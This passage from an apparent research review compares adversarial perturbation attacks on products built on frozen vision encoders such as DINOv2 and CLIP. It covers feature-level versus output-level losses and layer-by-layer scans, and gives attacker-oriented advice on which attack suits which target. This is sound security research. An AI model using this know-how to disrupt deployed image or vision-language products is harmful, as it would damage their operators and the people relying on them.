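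This plausibly explains why output-level attacks transfer poorly between separately trained classifiers. A small disturbance can push the surrogate over its decision boundary in its last layers, but another network may not have a boundary in the same place. The explanation is weaker when the surrogate and target share a frozen encoder, because any disturbance in the surrogate's encoder also occurs in the target's.

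### When a larger change does less damage

A large projection can come from a change that points partly in the wrong direction. Suppose the guide points along the first axis, and an attacker could change the features by either (12, 0) or (13, 6) within the budget. The projections are proportional to 12 and 13, so ILA would choose the second, although its cosine similarity with the guide is only 0.91.

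*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) showed that a deviation of this size matters. The experiment used two VGG-19 classifiers with identical lower layers but different upper ones, roughly like two products built on one frozen encoder. ILA's change had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with its guide, and it raised the target's loss less than a smaller change exactly along the guide did. Among changes with similar projections onto the guide, those that deviated more did less damage.

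An attacker may not be able to produce an exact change along the guide by altering pixels within the budget. Li and colleagues therefore dropped the separate guide. They split the surrogate into lower layers $h$ and upper layers $g$, and choose the image perturbation $\delta$ that maximises

$$L\left(g\left(h(x)+\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\left(h(x+\delta)-h(x)\right)\right),\,y\right)$$

With $\gamma=10$, the attacker computes how the perturbation changes the middle features, keeps a tenth of that change, and passes the result through the upper layers. The classification loss can be high only if this tenth is harmful, so the full change has to be large and in a direction that raises the loss. With $\gamma=1$, the method is an ordinary output-level attack. Li and colleagues call it intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD).

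They tested it on ImageNet with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 100 steps. The figures are success rates, first averaged over 13 target models and then for ViT-Base alone, which is one of the four vision transformers among the 13.

| Attack | 13 targets | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative attack | 22.4% | 4.4% |
| Output-level attack with random resizing | 46.9% | 12.8% |
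| ILA++, an improved ILA | 47.0% | 13.8% |
| ILPD | 57.1% | 20.4% |

ILPD beat every competitor, but ILA++ did no better on average than an output-level attack with random resizing. Changing the image at every step helped as much as moving the loss to a middle layer. The two techniques also work together, and ILPD with random resizing reached an average of 63.2%.

All these experiments compare classifiers that distinguish the same classes, and every attack uses labels. They show that disturbing middle layers helps an attacker who knows the task but lacks the target's weights. By contrast, someone attacking products built on a public encoder often has most of the target's weights but doesn't know what the head does.

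### One frozen encoder, two heads

Pulfer and colleagues tested this situation by training a classification head and a segmentation head on the last-layer output of the same frozen DINOv2 encoder. The images came from PascalVOC, a standard set of photographs with object labels and masks. Every attack had a PSNR target of 40 dB. The feature attacks minimised centred cosine similarity at the last layer, over the class token, the patch tokens or both. The output-level attacks used the loss of one head. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

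| Attack | Small: classification accuracy | Small: segmentation mIoU | Base: classification accuracy | Base: segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Class and patch tokens | 2.0 | 13.3 | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| Classification loss | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Segmentation loss | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |

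Disturbing the patch tokens was almost as effective on each task as the better output-level attack, and it used neither head. On the Base encoder, it reduced segmentation mIoU to 7.5, compared with 8.9 for the attack on the segmentation loss. This is possible because an attack on the segmentation loss doesn't minimise mIoU directly. It can keep raising the loss at pixels the model already gets wrong, which doesn't lower mIoU any further.

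The output-level attacks did not transfer equally well to the other task. Maximising the segmentation loss left the Small model's classification accuracy at 40.6%, but maximising the classification loss cut segmentation mIoU from 81.4 to 19.8, about as much as the attack on the class token did. In the example images, attacking the classification loss changed only the objects' labels and left the mask outlines nearly the same. This may explain the large drop, because a bus outlined perfectly but labelled as a train scores zero for both classes. The low mIoU may therefore overstate how much a classification attack would disrupt a product that needs shapes or distances but not labels, such as one that estimates depth.

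It is less obvious why attacking the patch tokens worked better even against the classifier. The head may use patch tokens as well as the class token, in which case an attack on the class token alone would miss part of its input. Including both kinds of token in the loss did slightly worse on both tasks than including only the patch tokens.

When Pulfer and colleagues repeated the comparison on 18 encoders, feature attacks were usually slightly less effective than output-level attacks. They were much less effective on two families, MAE and I-JEPA, which learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of an image. DINOv2 is a favourable case, and feature attacks were more effective than output-level attacks on it for classification. It is unclear why feature attacks are weak on MAE and I-JEPA. These encoders' features may contain a lot of detail that a linear head ignores, so an attack that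 treats all the detail equally would use much of its allowed perturbation on changes that don't affect the head's output.

The same kind of attack also worked on products with much more complicated heads:

| Product and encoder | Measure | Clean | After feature attack at 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification from text labels, CLIP | accuracy | 56.0 | 0.03 |
| Image retrieval, easy set, DINOv2 Small | mean average precision | 82.1 | 0.6 |
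| Image retrieval, easy set, DINOv2 Giant | mean average precision | 85.2 | 7.4 |
| Captioning, PaliGemma with a SigLIP encoder | CIDEr | 131.4 | 16.4 |
| Yes-or-no questions about images, PaliGemma | accuracy | 95.9 | 76.0 |
| Open questions about images, PaliGemma | accuracy | 76.9 | 41.6 |

PaliGemma joins its image encoder to a much larger language model, which the attacker never had to run. Together with the five tasks that Silva and colleagues disrupted, these results show that feature attacks can disrupt many tasks. Pulfer and colleagues compared them with output-level attacks only for classification and segmentation, so the results don't show that feature attacks are more effective on every task. They also note that their perturbations work less well after an image is resized or flipped, so the attack may do much less damage to a product that resizes its input.

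### Feature loss against segmentation losses

Even an attacker who knows the task may do better to ignore the head if the target's head differs from the surrogate's. Hu and colleagues tested this in 2024 on open-vocabulary segmentation models built on CLIP encoders. They compared PRM, applied to all layers of the public Base encoder, with attacks that maximise the training loss of a complete segmentation model, either SAN or DeOP. All the attacks used the same settings, including a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table gives mIoU scores on Pascal Context, a set of photographs with 59 labelled classes, with dashes where the surrogate and target are the same model.

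| Target and its encoder | Clean | Loss of SAN | Loss of DeOP | PRM on CLIP Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, ViT-Base | 54.1 | – | 35.0 | 6.1 |
| SAN, ViT-Large | 57.7 | 36.5 | 41.7 | 14.4 |
| DeOP, ViT-Base | 48.7 | 37.2 | – | 5.7 |
| ZegFormer, ViT-Base | 41.3 | 27.9 | 29.7 | 9.1 |
| CAT-Seg, ViT-Large | 62.0 | 51.0 | 47.6 | 21.6 |
| FC-CLIP, ConvNeXt-Large | 57.0 | 47.3 | 44.6 | 24.8 |

Hu and colleagues compared PRM with a segmentation loss on a different model 32 times, and PRM did more damage every time. The surrogate and target always performed the same task and often used encoders of the same design, so the output-level attack is probably weaker because it depends on a particular head. For example, the gradient of SAN's loss passes through parts that ZegFormer doesn't have, while PRM's gradient passes only through the public CLIP encoder. Every target's encoder is either derived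 from that one or pretrained in a similar way.

PRM's advantage was larger still when the task changed too. LLaVA, a chatbot that accepts images, had a CIDEr captioning score of 106.9 on clean images. Attacks on the two segmentation losses left it at about 101, while PRM cut it to 57.0. PRM also lowered LLaVA's accuracy on questions about images from 54.1% to 37.6%, compared with 52.3% and 53.8% for the segmentation losses. Hu and colleagues suggest that question-answering accuracy falls less because such models can often guess the answer from the question's wording. That would also fit PaliGemma's relatively high score on yes-or-no questions.

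These tests don't show that feature attacks generally beat output-level ones. When Hu and colleagues replaced token-by-token cosine with Euclidean distance, still over all layers of the same encoder, the feature attack was weaker than attacks on the losses of two segmentation models. It was weaker than the attack on SAN's loss for 11 of 16 targets and weaker than the attack on DeOP's for 14 of 16. The output-level baseline could probably be improved too. It simply maximises the training loss, although specialised attacks on models that label every pixel already existed and Hu and colleagues drew on them in designing PRM.

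### When the output-level attack transfers better

Pulfer and colleagues also report a result unfavourable to feature attacks. They made adversarial images on iBOT, an encoder trained with self-distillation and the prediction of hidden patches, and tested them on classifiers built on three other frozen encoders. Attacks at 40 dB rarely transferred to other encoders, so the researchers allowed a larger change, at 32 dB (about 6.4 grey levels RMS). The scores are accuracy on Imagenette for Base models.

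| Optimiser | Loss | iBOT (the surrogate) | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 85.8 | 71.5 | 90.5 |
| PGD | features | 0.1 | 75.1 | 49.5 | 85.5 |
| PGD | classification | 5.5 | 63.3 | 44.3 | 83.1 |
| Momentum | features | 5.1 | 50.5 | 38.3 | 80.0 |
| Momentum | classification | 5.5 | 42.8 | 33.1 | 69.4 |
| Structure-invariant attack | features | 0.5 | 17.9 | 13.5 | 39.2 |
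| Structure-invariant attack | classification | 2.5 | 20.7 | 17.6 | 42.1 |

With plain PGD, the feature attack reduced iBOT's accuracy almost to zero, but the classification loss did more damage to the other three encoders. The same was true with momentum. On ResNet18, ILA had shown the reverse, doing less damage to the surrogate and more to the targets than an attack on the output. The reason may be that the attacks overfit to different things. An attack on ResNet18's output overfits to that network's decision boundary, and moving back to a middle layer reduces this overfitting. An attack on all of iBOT's final features overfits to details of iBOT, many of them irrelevant to recognising objects. The classification loss concentrates the change on features that help distinguish objects, and other encoders are more likely to use similar features.

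The order reverses again with the structure-invariant attack, where the feature attack led by 3 to 4 points. This method splits the image into blocks, transforms each one at random and uses the gradients from the altered copies. A perturbation that works only through a fine detail of iBOT's response is unlikely to work on many different copies, so the method discourages fitting the perturbation too closely to iBOT.

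Those leads are small, and the test covers one surrogate. The optimiser had a far larger effect than the loss. Switching from PGD to the structure-invariant attack lowered DINOv2's accuracy by more than 40 points with either loss, while changing the loss never shifted any target's accuracy by more than 12 points. Researchers who give their feature attack a better optimiser than their output-level baseline could easily attribute the optimiser's gain to the loss.

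### What a shared set-up changes

Wang and colleagues designed their 2026 benchmark to prevent this kind of unfair comparison. They reran more than a hundred attacks, grouped by method. In most groups the surrogate is ResNet-50, the limit is 16/255, and untargeted attacks run for 10 steps on the same 1,000 images. The table gives attack success rates for some of the strongest entries and, for reference, the basic momentum attack. The averages cover eight ordinary classifiers, including the surrogate, and five defences.

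| Attack | How it differs from the momentum attack | ViT | Swin transformer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum (MI-FGSM) | – | 14.5% | 28.1% | 38.3% |
| P2FA | disturbs features according to their importance | 43.7% | 83.2% | 69.3% |
| BFA | suppresses features specific to the surrogate | 52.7% | 82.3% | about 71% |
| Structure-invariant attack | transforms blocks of the image | 50.0% | 83.6% | 71.1% |
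| MEF | seeks a loss that stays high when the image changes slightly | 68.4% | 88.3% | 77.5% |
| OPS | transforms the image and adds random perturbations | 90.6% | 96.3% | 91.2% |

The best attacks with a feature-based objective, BFA and P2FA, nearly doubled the success of the momentum attack but did not match the best output-level methods, MEF and OPS, which keep the ordinary classification loss and change how the attacker computes its gradient. ILA, which had beaten a momentum attack on every target in 2019, was roughly level with one here. The surrogate, images and budget all differ from the 2019 test, so this doesn't show that the original result was wrong, but an advantage of a few points evidently doesn't hold in every setting.

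Many of the strongest methods also need more computation than MI-FGSM for the same number of steps, because they average the gradients of several altered images at every step. Wang and colleagues did not test combinations of methods from different groups. A feature loss optimised with OPS might beat both OPS and BFA, much as random resizing improved ILPD.

Most of the feature attacks in the benchmark use class labels to decide which features matter. Wang and colleagues conclude that the important step is to find and attack the features that many models rely on, whereas PRM and ATCS treat all patches alike. Some methods avoid labels by training a second network to generate perturbations. Of these, LTP maximises the distance between clean and attacked features and averaged 75.1%, better than BFA, while DSVA disturbs the features of DINO and MAE and averaged 58.5%. DSVA is the closest to an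 attack from a public pretrained encoder, and none of its 13 targets was the surrogate. Label-free feature attacks can therefore transfer to unfamiliar classifiers, though the benchmark's best output-level attack was much more successful.

### Which attack suits which target

If the attacker knows both the frozen encoder and the task, an output-level attack is usually slightly stronger, but the advantage can be tiny. On the Small DINOv2 encoder, using the segmentation loss instead of disturbing patch tokens lowers mIoU by a further 2.4 points if the target is a segmentation model. If the target is a classifier, the segmentation loss lowers accuracy by 40.5 points less than disturbing patch tokens does. Counting points on the two scales equally, the attacker would have to be about 94% sure that the task is segmentation before the segmentation loss became the better choice. The case for the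 task loss is stronger for MAE and I-JEPA. An attacker who knows the task can also find out in advance which attack works better by training a head on the public encoder and trying both attacks on it.

When the task is unknown but the encoder is public, feature attacks are the better choice on present evidence. The attacker doesn't have to guess the head, and in tests on DINOv2 and CLIP these attacks severely damaged nearly every kind of product. The choice of loss still matters, since Euclidean distance gave poor results. Attacking a classification loss is a reasonable second choice when the product has to name objects.

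If the target's encoder is unknown, the attacker gains most from a good optimiser and from transforming the image during the attack, and the choice between features and output matters less. If the task is known, the 2026 benchmark supports using the classification loss with one of these stronger methods. If the task is also unknown, the attacker cannot confidently compute a task loss and has to rely on features. PRM's success against targets with different encoders is encouraging for such an attacker, but those targets all used CLIP encoders, so it is weak evidence that the attack would work on a product built on an unrelated one.

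## What happens when each layer is attacked in turn

In a layer scan, researchers repeat the same attack, changing only the layer at which they compute the loss. The layer that gives the strongest attack differs between published scans. It may be an early layer, a middle one, the second-to-last or the last. The scans also use different encoders, losses, budgets and targets, which may explain much of the disagreement.

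### A frozen DINOv2 encoder

The most complete scan uses the simplest kind of target, a frozen encoder with small heads on its last layer. Pulfer and colleagues attacked each of the 12 layers of DINOv2 Small at 40 dB, with 50 steps and centred cosine similarity as the loss. They attacked the patch tokens in one scan and the class token in another. The target heads classified and segmented PascalVOC photographs. For each attack they also measured the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked class tokens at layer 12, listed in the table as the final cosine.

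| Layer attacked | Patch tokens: accuracy | mIoU | Final cosine | Class token: accuracy | mIoU | Final cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 | 1 | 96.3 | 81.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 49.9 | 38.8 | 0.4 | 64.5 | 51.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 56.6 | 45.4 | 0.5 | 51.5 | 41.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 18.7 | 21.3 | 0.1 | 27.1 | 30.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 43.4 | 42.9 | 0.3 | 32.2 | 34.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 72.6 | 50.1 | 0.5 | 89.8 | 64.3 | 0.7 |
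| 6 | 60.7 | 42.6 | 0.4 | 91.1 | 63.9 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 38.5 | 32.5 | 0.2 | 82.4 | 61.2 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 9.8 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 44.0 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 5.8 | 22.4 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 27.6 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 23.1 | 0.0 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 0.0 |
| 11 | 2.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 22.1 | 0.0 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 11.5 | −0.3 | 7.5 | 19.1 | −0.8 |

An attack on the patch tokens of layer 3 cuts accuracy to 18.7%, but the same attack on layer 5 leaves it at 72.6%. After layer 5, the damage grows at almost every layer, until accuracy reaches 0.1% at layer 12. The pattern is the same for segmentation.

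Attacking the class token produces a more extreme version of this pattern. At layer 6, the attack barely affects the classifier, which still labels 91.1% of images correctly. Moving the attack from layer 4 to layer 5 raises accuracy from 32.2% to 89.8%, so a researcher who tested only one of these layers could badly misjudge the other.

Attacking the patch tokens did more damage than attacking the class token at every layer except 2 and 4, on both tasks. The difference was largest at layer 8, where accuracy was 9.8% after the patch-token attack and 64.1% after the class-token attack. How effective it is to attack layer 8 therefore depends on which tokens are in the loss.

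Layer 12 was the best layer in three of the four comparisons. The exception was the class-token attack on the classifier, where layer 11 did better by 1.3 points. Some of that small difference may be noise, because Pulfer and colleagues got 7.9% instead of 7.5% when they ran what appears to be the same attack on layer 12 in their main experiment.

The final cosine helps explain the shape, since accuracy in the patch-token scan falls almost exactly in step with it. An attack on a middle layer fails here because little of the disturbance reaches layer 12, where the heads take their input. Pulfer and colleagues were not surprised that the last layer did best, for the same reason, but they did not explain why attacks on the middle layers were weak.

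Once the class token has turned far enough, a lower cosine similarity does not always mean a more effective attack. The class-token attack on layer 11 brings the final cosine similarity to about 0. The attack on layer 12 drives it to −0.8, almost the opposite direction, but the classifier did no worse than under the layer 11 attack.

This is one scan of one small encoder. DINOv2's developers distilled the smaller models from the largest one, training them to imitate it. The larger models might have weak and strong layers in different places.

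### Three encoders and their fine-tuned versions

Zheng and colleagues compared pretraining methods by attacking each layer of three 12-layer Base encoders in turn. The encoders were pretrained with MAE, DINO and AugReg. The attacks used the ATCS loss and changed each pixel by at most 10/255. The targets were classifiers made by fully fine-tuning the same encoders.

They ranked the layers in two ways. The first ranking used only the pretrained encoder. They attacked each layer on CIFAR-10 images and recorded how low ATCS fell at that layer. The second ranking used the attacks' average success rate against the fine-tuned classifiers across ten datasets.

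| Pretraining | Layers where ATCS fell lowest | Single layers with the highest success rate | Attack on all layers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1 to 3 | early | worse than attacking selected layers |
| DINO | 7 to 9 | middle | about as good as attacking selected layers |
| AugReg | 11 and 12 | middle | about as good as attacking selected layers |

The two rankings agree for MAE and DINO but not for AugReg. An attacker who relied on ATCS would choose the last two layers of AugReg, but attacks on its middle layers fooled more of the fine-tuned classifiers on average over ten datasets. Using ATCS can therefore lead to the wrong choice of layers, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as a good and consistent indicator of transferability whichever layer it comes from. They base this on a chart for CIFAR-10, on which attack success rises as ATCS falls.

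There are at least two reasons to expect this. First, ATCS at layer 12 measures how far the attacker can turn the pretrained encoder's features, but the attack's success depends on the features of a copy whose weights have changed. Second, raw ATCS values may be as hard to compare between layers as between encoders.

Zheng and colleagues' other choices favour the success rates. When they compared losses, they attacked layer 8 of AugReg rather than layer 11 or 12. When they tuned the layer for their Euclidean baseline, they chose layer 8 of 12 for the Small and Base models and layer 16 of 24 for Large, two thirds of the way through each.

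However, the success-rate comparison may not have been equally fair to all layers, because it used 10 steps of the same size at every layer. In their main attack, Zheng and colleagues take three large steps at layer 1 and 20 smaller ones at later layers, because they found that large steps work better near the input. The step size in the comparison was between these two, so late layers might have done better with more steps of a smaller size.

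Two other results support the finding that MAE is weak near the input. The Euclidean attack on layer 8 fooled fine-tuned MAE classifiers on 71.4% of images on average, compared with 82.5% for DINO and 93.6% for AugReg. Ban and Dong's attack on shallow layers showed the opposite pattern and worked best on MAE.

The evidence supports a difference between MAE and the other two encoders, but not between self-supervised and supervised training in general. Zheng and colleagues also suggest that older supervised models are weakest in their middle and deep layers and newer self-supervised ones in their shallow layers, but their own results for DINO contradict this. DINO is self-supervised, and its weakest layers are in the middle, as AugReg's are by success rate.

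### One layer or all of them

Hu and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to choose a layer at all by comparing PRM on every layer of a CLIP encoder with PRM on one middle layer and on the last layer. They used the same segmentation models and settings as in their comparison of losses, including the 8/255 limit, and again measured mIoU on COCO-Stuff.

| Target and its encoder | Clean | ViT-Base surrogate: all layers | Middle | Last | ConvNeXt-Large surrogate: all layers | Middle | Last |
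|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Seg, ViT-Base | 46.2 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 11.2 | 23.3 | 38.2 | 34.4 |
| CAT-Seg, ViT-Large | 50.4 | 22.4 | 30.8 | 35.0 | 32.1 | 46.0 | 41.2 |
| SED, ConvNeXt-Base | 46.2 | 11.6 | 15.4 | 23.8 | 4.4 | 26.3 | 16.9 |
| SED, ConvNeXt-Large | 49.6 | 22.5 | 28.6 | 34.7 | 5.7 | 38.3 | 17.7 |
| FC-CLIP, ResNet-50 | 54.9 | 13.3 | 18.4 | 26.3 | 5.3 | 25.1 | 18.6 |
| FC-CLIP, ResNet-50×64 | 60.5 | 30.9 | 37.3 | 43.7 | 7.1 | 40.8 | 20.2 |
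| FC-CLIP, ConvNeXt-Large | 63.2 | 34.4 | 41.6 | 48.3 | 0.6 | 47.5 | 2.8 |

Attacking every layer did the most damage in all 14 comparisons. With the vision transformer as surrogate, it lowered mIoU by 4 to 8 points more than attacking the better single layer. With ConvNeXt, the difference was usually 9 to 13 points. But Hu and colleagues tested only two single layers in each network, so another layer might have come closer to the full attack. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, however, attacking all layers of MAE was a poor choice.

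The two surrogates gave opposite single-layer results. Attacking layer 6 of the vision transformer transferred better than attacking layer 12 on all seven targets, while attacking the last layer of ConvNeXt transferred better than attacking its middle layer on all seven. Both results need some checking.

Hu and colleagues' results probably contain a copying error, because six of the seven scores for attacking the transformer's last layer match those for the attack without random resizing. The seventh score suggests that the error is more likely to be in the results without resizing. In their other tests of the attack's design on COCO-Stuff, also with a vision transformer as surrogate, FC-CLIP scored 2.6 to 4.7 points higher with its ConvNeXt-Large encoder than with ResNet-50×64. The last-layer scores fit this pattern, with a difference of 4.5 points, but in the scores without resizing the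 ConvNeXt version is 4.7 points lower. The comparison between layers 6 and 12 therefore probably stands.

In the ConvNeXt comparison, the problem is that the middle layer's location is unclear. Hu and colleagues describe it as layer 6 of the first stage, but the standard ConvNeXt-Large has only three blocks in its first stage and 36 overall. They may have meant the sixth block of the network or the sixth block of the third stage, which is the twelfth overall. Both are in the first third of the network. The result therefore shows that attacking the last layer works better than attacking an early one, but it doesn't show how well attacking a layer halfway through would work.

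### Scanning for transfer to unrelated classifiers

The target models in the next scan share no pretrained weights with the surrogate. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced dSVA, the attack on DINO and MAE features in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark. dSVA trains a second network, the generator, to produce a perturbation in a single pass instead of optimising one for each image. The generator learns from ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and can change each pixel value by at most 10 grey levels.

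The generator's loss is the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features at one layer, with a weight for each patch:

$$\mathcal{L}=\cos\left(F^{\ell}(x)\odot\gamma S^{\ell},\;F^{\ell}(x')\odot\gamma S^{\ell}\right)$$

$F^{\ell}$ stands for the features at layer $\ell$, $x'$ for the attacked image and $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication. $S^{\ell}$ is the class token's attention to each patch, averaged over the attention heads. These weights direct the attack towards patches that are important to the encoder, often those in the foreground. Wu and colleagues set the scale factor $\gamma$ to 100, but it cancels out because cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length. The patch weights would also cancel if the cosine were computed token by token, as in ATCS, so they can affect this loss only if it compares several tokens together.

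Wu and colleagues varied which layer they attacked and measured how often the resulting images fooled 12 ImageNet classifiers. Six were convolutional networks, five were vision transformers and one was an MLP-Mixer, which has neither convolutions nor attention. Testing each layer requires training a new generator, which takes about four hours on one graphics card.

With both DINO and MAE, transfer tended to rise with depth and then dropped at the final layer. Wu and colleagues suggest that the last layer is too specialised for its training task. They number the layers they scanned from 1 to 11 and call 11 the last, but a Base encoder has 12 layers, so their count probably starts at 0. If so, the best layer is the eleventh of the 12, and they did not scan the first.

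Wu and colleagues also compared four kinds of features at the eleventh layer: the queries, keys and values inside self-attention, and the tokens that the layer passes on. Tokens always gave the weakest transfer, especially for MAE. Queries worked best for MAE and keys for DINO, though the differences were smaller for DINO. In visualisations, they found values and tokens noisier than queries and keys.

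This result complicates comparison with other scans, because PRM, ATCS and Pulfer and colleagues' attack all disturb tokens, which was the weakest choice in this one. Wu and colleagues' reason for preferring DINO's keys is doubtful. They link queries to DINO's student network and keys to its teacher, but each network computes its own queries and keys.

The full attack trains one generator on DINO's keys and MAE's queries together, weighting the two losses equally. The table shows the average share of images that fooled each group of classifiers. CDA is an earlier attack that also uses a generator, here trained on a supervised vision transformer.

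| Attack | Six convolutional networks | Five vision transformers | MLP-Mixer | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSVA with DINO | 78.8% | 45.9% | 78.8% | 65.1% |
| dSVA with MAE | 83.4% | 48.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| dSVA with both | 91.7% | 63.6% | 85.4% | 79.5% |
| CDA, supervised ViT-Base | 84.7% | 63.6% | 80.6% | 75.6% |

Combining the two encoders raised the average by about 14 points, and equal weights or slightly more weight on MAE worked best. Wu and colleagues attribute the attack's success to self-supervised features. When they used the same loss on a supervised encoder, the attack transferred less well to every target. But CDA with a supervised encoder beat both single-encoder versions of dSVA and tied with the combined version on vision transformers, so the benefit of self-supervised features evidently depends on the loss.

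The combined version of the attack also worked on six models defended by training on adversarial examples, fooling them on 73% of images on average. Against eight models with stronger defences, it succeeded on only 18%, even with a larger limit of 16 grey levels. On other classification tasks, it fooled classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft on 47% to 90% of images, but classifiers of house numbers on only about 9%.

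Wu and colleagues did not repeat the layer scan on these harder targets, so the evidence for preferring the eleventh layer comes from ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The preference may also be partly due to the use of a generator, which has to learn changes that work across many images.

### Scans from 2026

In *Corrupting Attention* (2026), Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues attacked DETR-R50 one layer at a time. This model draws a labelled box around each object in an image. Its ResNet-50 first turns the image into a grid of features. Six transformer layers then refine the grid, and a decoder uses the sixth layer's output to find the objects.

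The attack disturbs the scores that each layer uses to decide which tokens attend to which. In its simplest form, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{n_h|\mathcal{O}|\,S}\sum_{m}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{O}}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(Z^{(m)}_{ts}\right)^2$$

Here $Z^{(m)}_{ts}$ is the score between tokens $t$ and $s$ in attention head $m$, before the softmax turns scores into weights. $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of tokens inside detected objects, $S$ is the number of tokens and $n_h$ is the number of heads. If all the scores reach zero, every object token attends equally to the whole image, and its attention weights no longer carry information about its surroundings.

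Jayasundara and colleagues attacked each layer of a model and tested the attacks on that same model, using 10 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The scores are mean average precision on COCO photographs, which measures how well the predicted boxes and labels match the true ones.

| Clean | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
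| 42.1 | 3.60 | 4.61 | 7.36 | 3.36 | 2.57 | 0.97 | 1.03 |

Attacking the last layer again works best, and attacking a middle layer works worst. But the resemblance to DINOv2 is limited, because even the attack on layer 3 removes more than four fifths of the clean score. The image also passes through ResNet-50 before it reaches layer 1, so layer 1 is not an early layer of the whole model. Attacking all six layers works no better than attacking only the sixth, unlike in Hu and colleagues' tests on CLIP.

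The form of the loss mattered about as much as the layer. When Jayasundara and colleagues attacked the last layer's attention weights after the softmax, instead of the attention scores before it, the attack left a score of 7.96. That is slightly worse for the attacker than targeting the pre-softmax scores at the least effective layer.

In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) attacked Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, which are larger systems that combine an image encoder with a language model. They used very small changes, from about 0.5 to 1.3 grey levels. They tested each layer of the image encoder, the language model and the connection between them on a few validation images, then kept the layers that gave the strongest attack.

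At those layers, the attack pushes features towards directions that the next linear map almost erases. On Qwen2.5-VL, this worked better than lowering the cosine similarity at every block of both the image encoder and the language model, and it worked best without any cosine loss. Attacking a few well-chosen layers can evidently be enough, but the loss changed along with the layers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the choice of layers contributed. Ramanaik and colleagues had full access to every model they attacked and did not test transfer to others.

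### Sorting out the disagreements

The table lists the scans by encoder and target. Hu and colleagues tested only two layers, so their best layer is the better of those two.

| Encoder attacked | Budget | Target | Layer the target reads | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Small | 40 dB | heads on the same frozen encoder | last | last, or 11 in one case |
| MAE Base | 10/255 | fully fine-tuned copies | last | early |
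| DINO and AugReg Base | 10/255 | fully fine-tuned copies | last | middle |
| CLIP ViT-Base | 8/255 | segmentation models with various CLIP encoders | varies | middle |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-Large | 8/255 | the same segmentation models | varies | last |
| DINO and MAE Base | 10/255 | unrelated ImageNet classifiers | none of the surrogate's | 11 |
| DETR-R50 | 8/255 | the same model | last | last |

Zheng and colleagues' comparison is the best evidence that the pretraining method affects which layers are most vulnerable, because the three encoders have the same architecture and faced the same attack. But the pretraining method cannot be the whole explanation, because MAE was most vulnerable near the input in their experiment and near the output in Wu and colleagues', under the same per-pixel limit.

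Some of the apparent conflict over self-distilled encoders arises because papers use "middle" for different layers. Zheng and colleagues use it for layers 7 to 9 of DINO, where attacks worked well. In DINOv2, attacks on layers 5 to 7 worked poorly, but attacks on the patch tokens of layers 8 and 9 cut accuracy below 10%. Both results therefore support attacking layers 8 and 9, even though one paper recommends the middle layers and the other warns against them.

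Attacking the last layer worked best for DINOv2 and DETR, whose heads or decoder use that layer's output and whose encoders have not changed since the attack. This makes the result hard to apply to heads that use other layers. The attack on layer 6 of DINOv2 looks weak because little of the damage survives to layer 12. The same attack might be among the strongest against a head that uses layer 6's output, because the later layers would not have reduced the disturbance.

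Hu and colleagues point out that some of their targets, such as SAN, have such heads, which take features from selected encoder layers. They give this as a reason to attack every layer. No scan changes only the layer the head is attached to, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Attacking the last layer tends to lose its advantage as the target becomes less like the surrogate. It worked best against heads on a shared, frozen DINOv2 encoder, but attacking middle layers worked better against fine-tuned copies of DINO and AugReg, and attacking the second-to-last layer worked better against unrelated classifiers.

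Hu and colleagues' results show the same trend. With the vision transformer as surrogate, the last layer trailed the middle one by 1 point on the target with a ViT-Base encoder, 4 points on the target with a ViT-Large encoder, and 6 to 8 points on the convolutional targets. With ConvNeXt-Large as surrogate, the last layer was always ahead, by 45 points on FC-CLIP, which has the same type of encoder, but by only 4 or 5 points on the vision transformers. These comparisons use the same loss, budget and images, so they are better evidence than comparisons between papers.

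MAE does not fit this trend. A fine-tuned copy of MAE is more like the original than an unrelated classifier is, yet the best layer for attacking the copy is much earlier. The reason could be the target, the use of queries instead of tokens, or the generator. An experiment could isolate the effect of the target by attacking the tokens of each MAE layer with one method and testing the same images on a frozen copy, a fine-tuned copy and an unrelated classifier.

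## Why some layers are more vulnerable than others

An attack on an internal layer can fool a product built on the encoder only if a small change to the image moves that layer's features a long way and enough of this movement remains after the later layers to affect the head. A layer may meet only one of these conditions, so a layer whose features are easy to disturb can still be a poor target.

### Moving the features and reaching the head

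A constructed example shows how the two conditions can conflict. Imagine a tiny network whose input, middle layer and output each hold two numbers. The first half of the network multiplies the two numbers by 3 and 1, and the second half multiplies them by 0.1 and 2:

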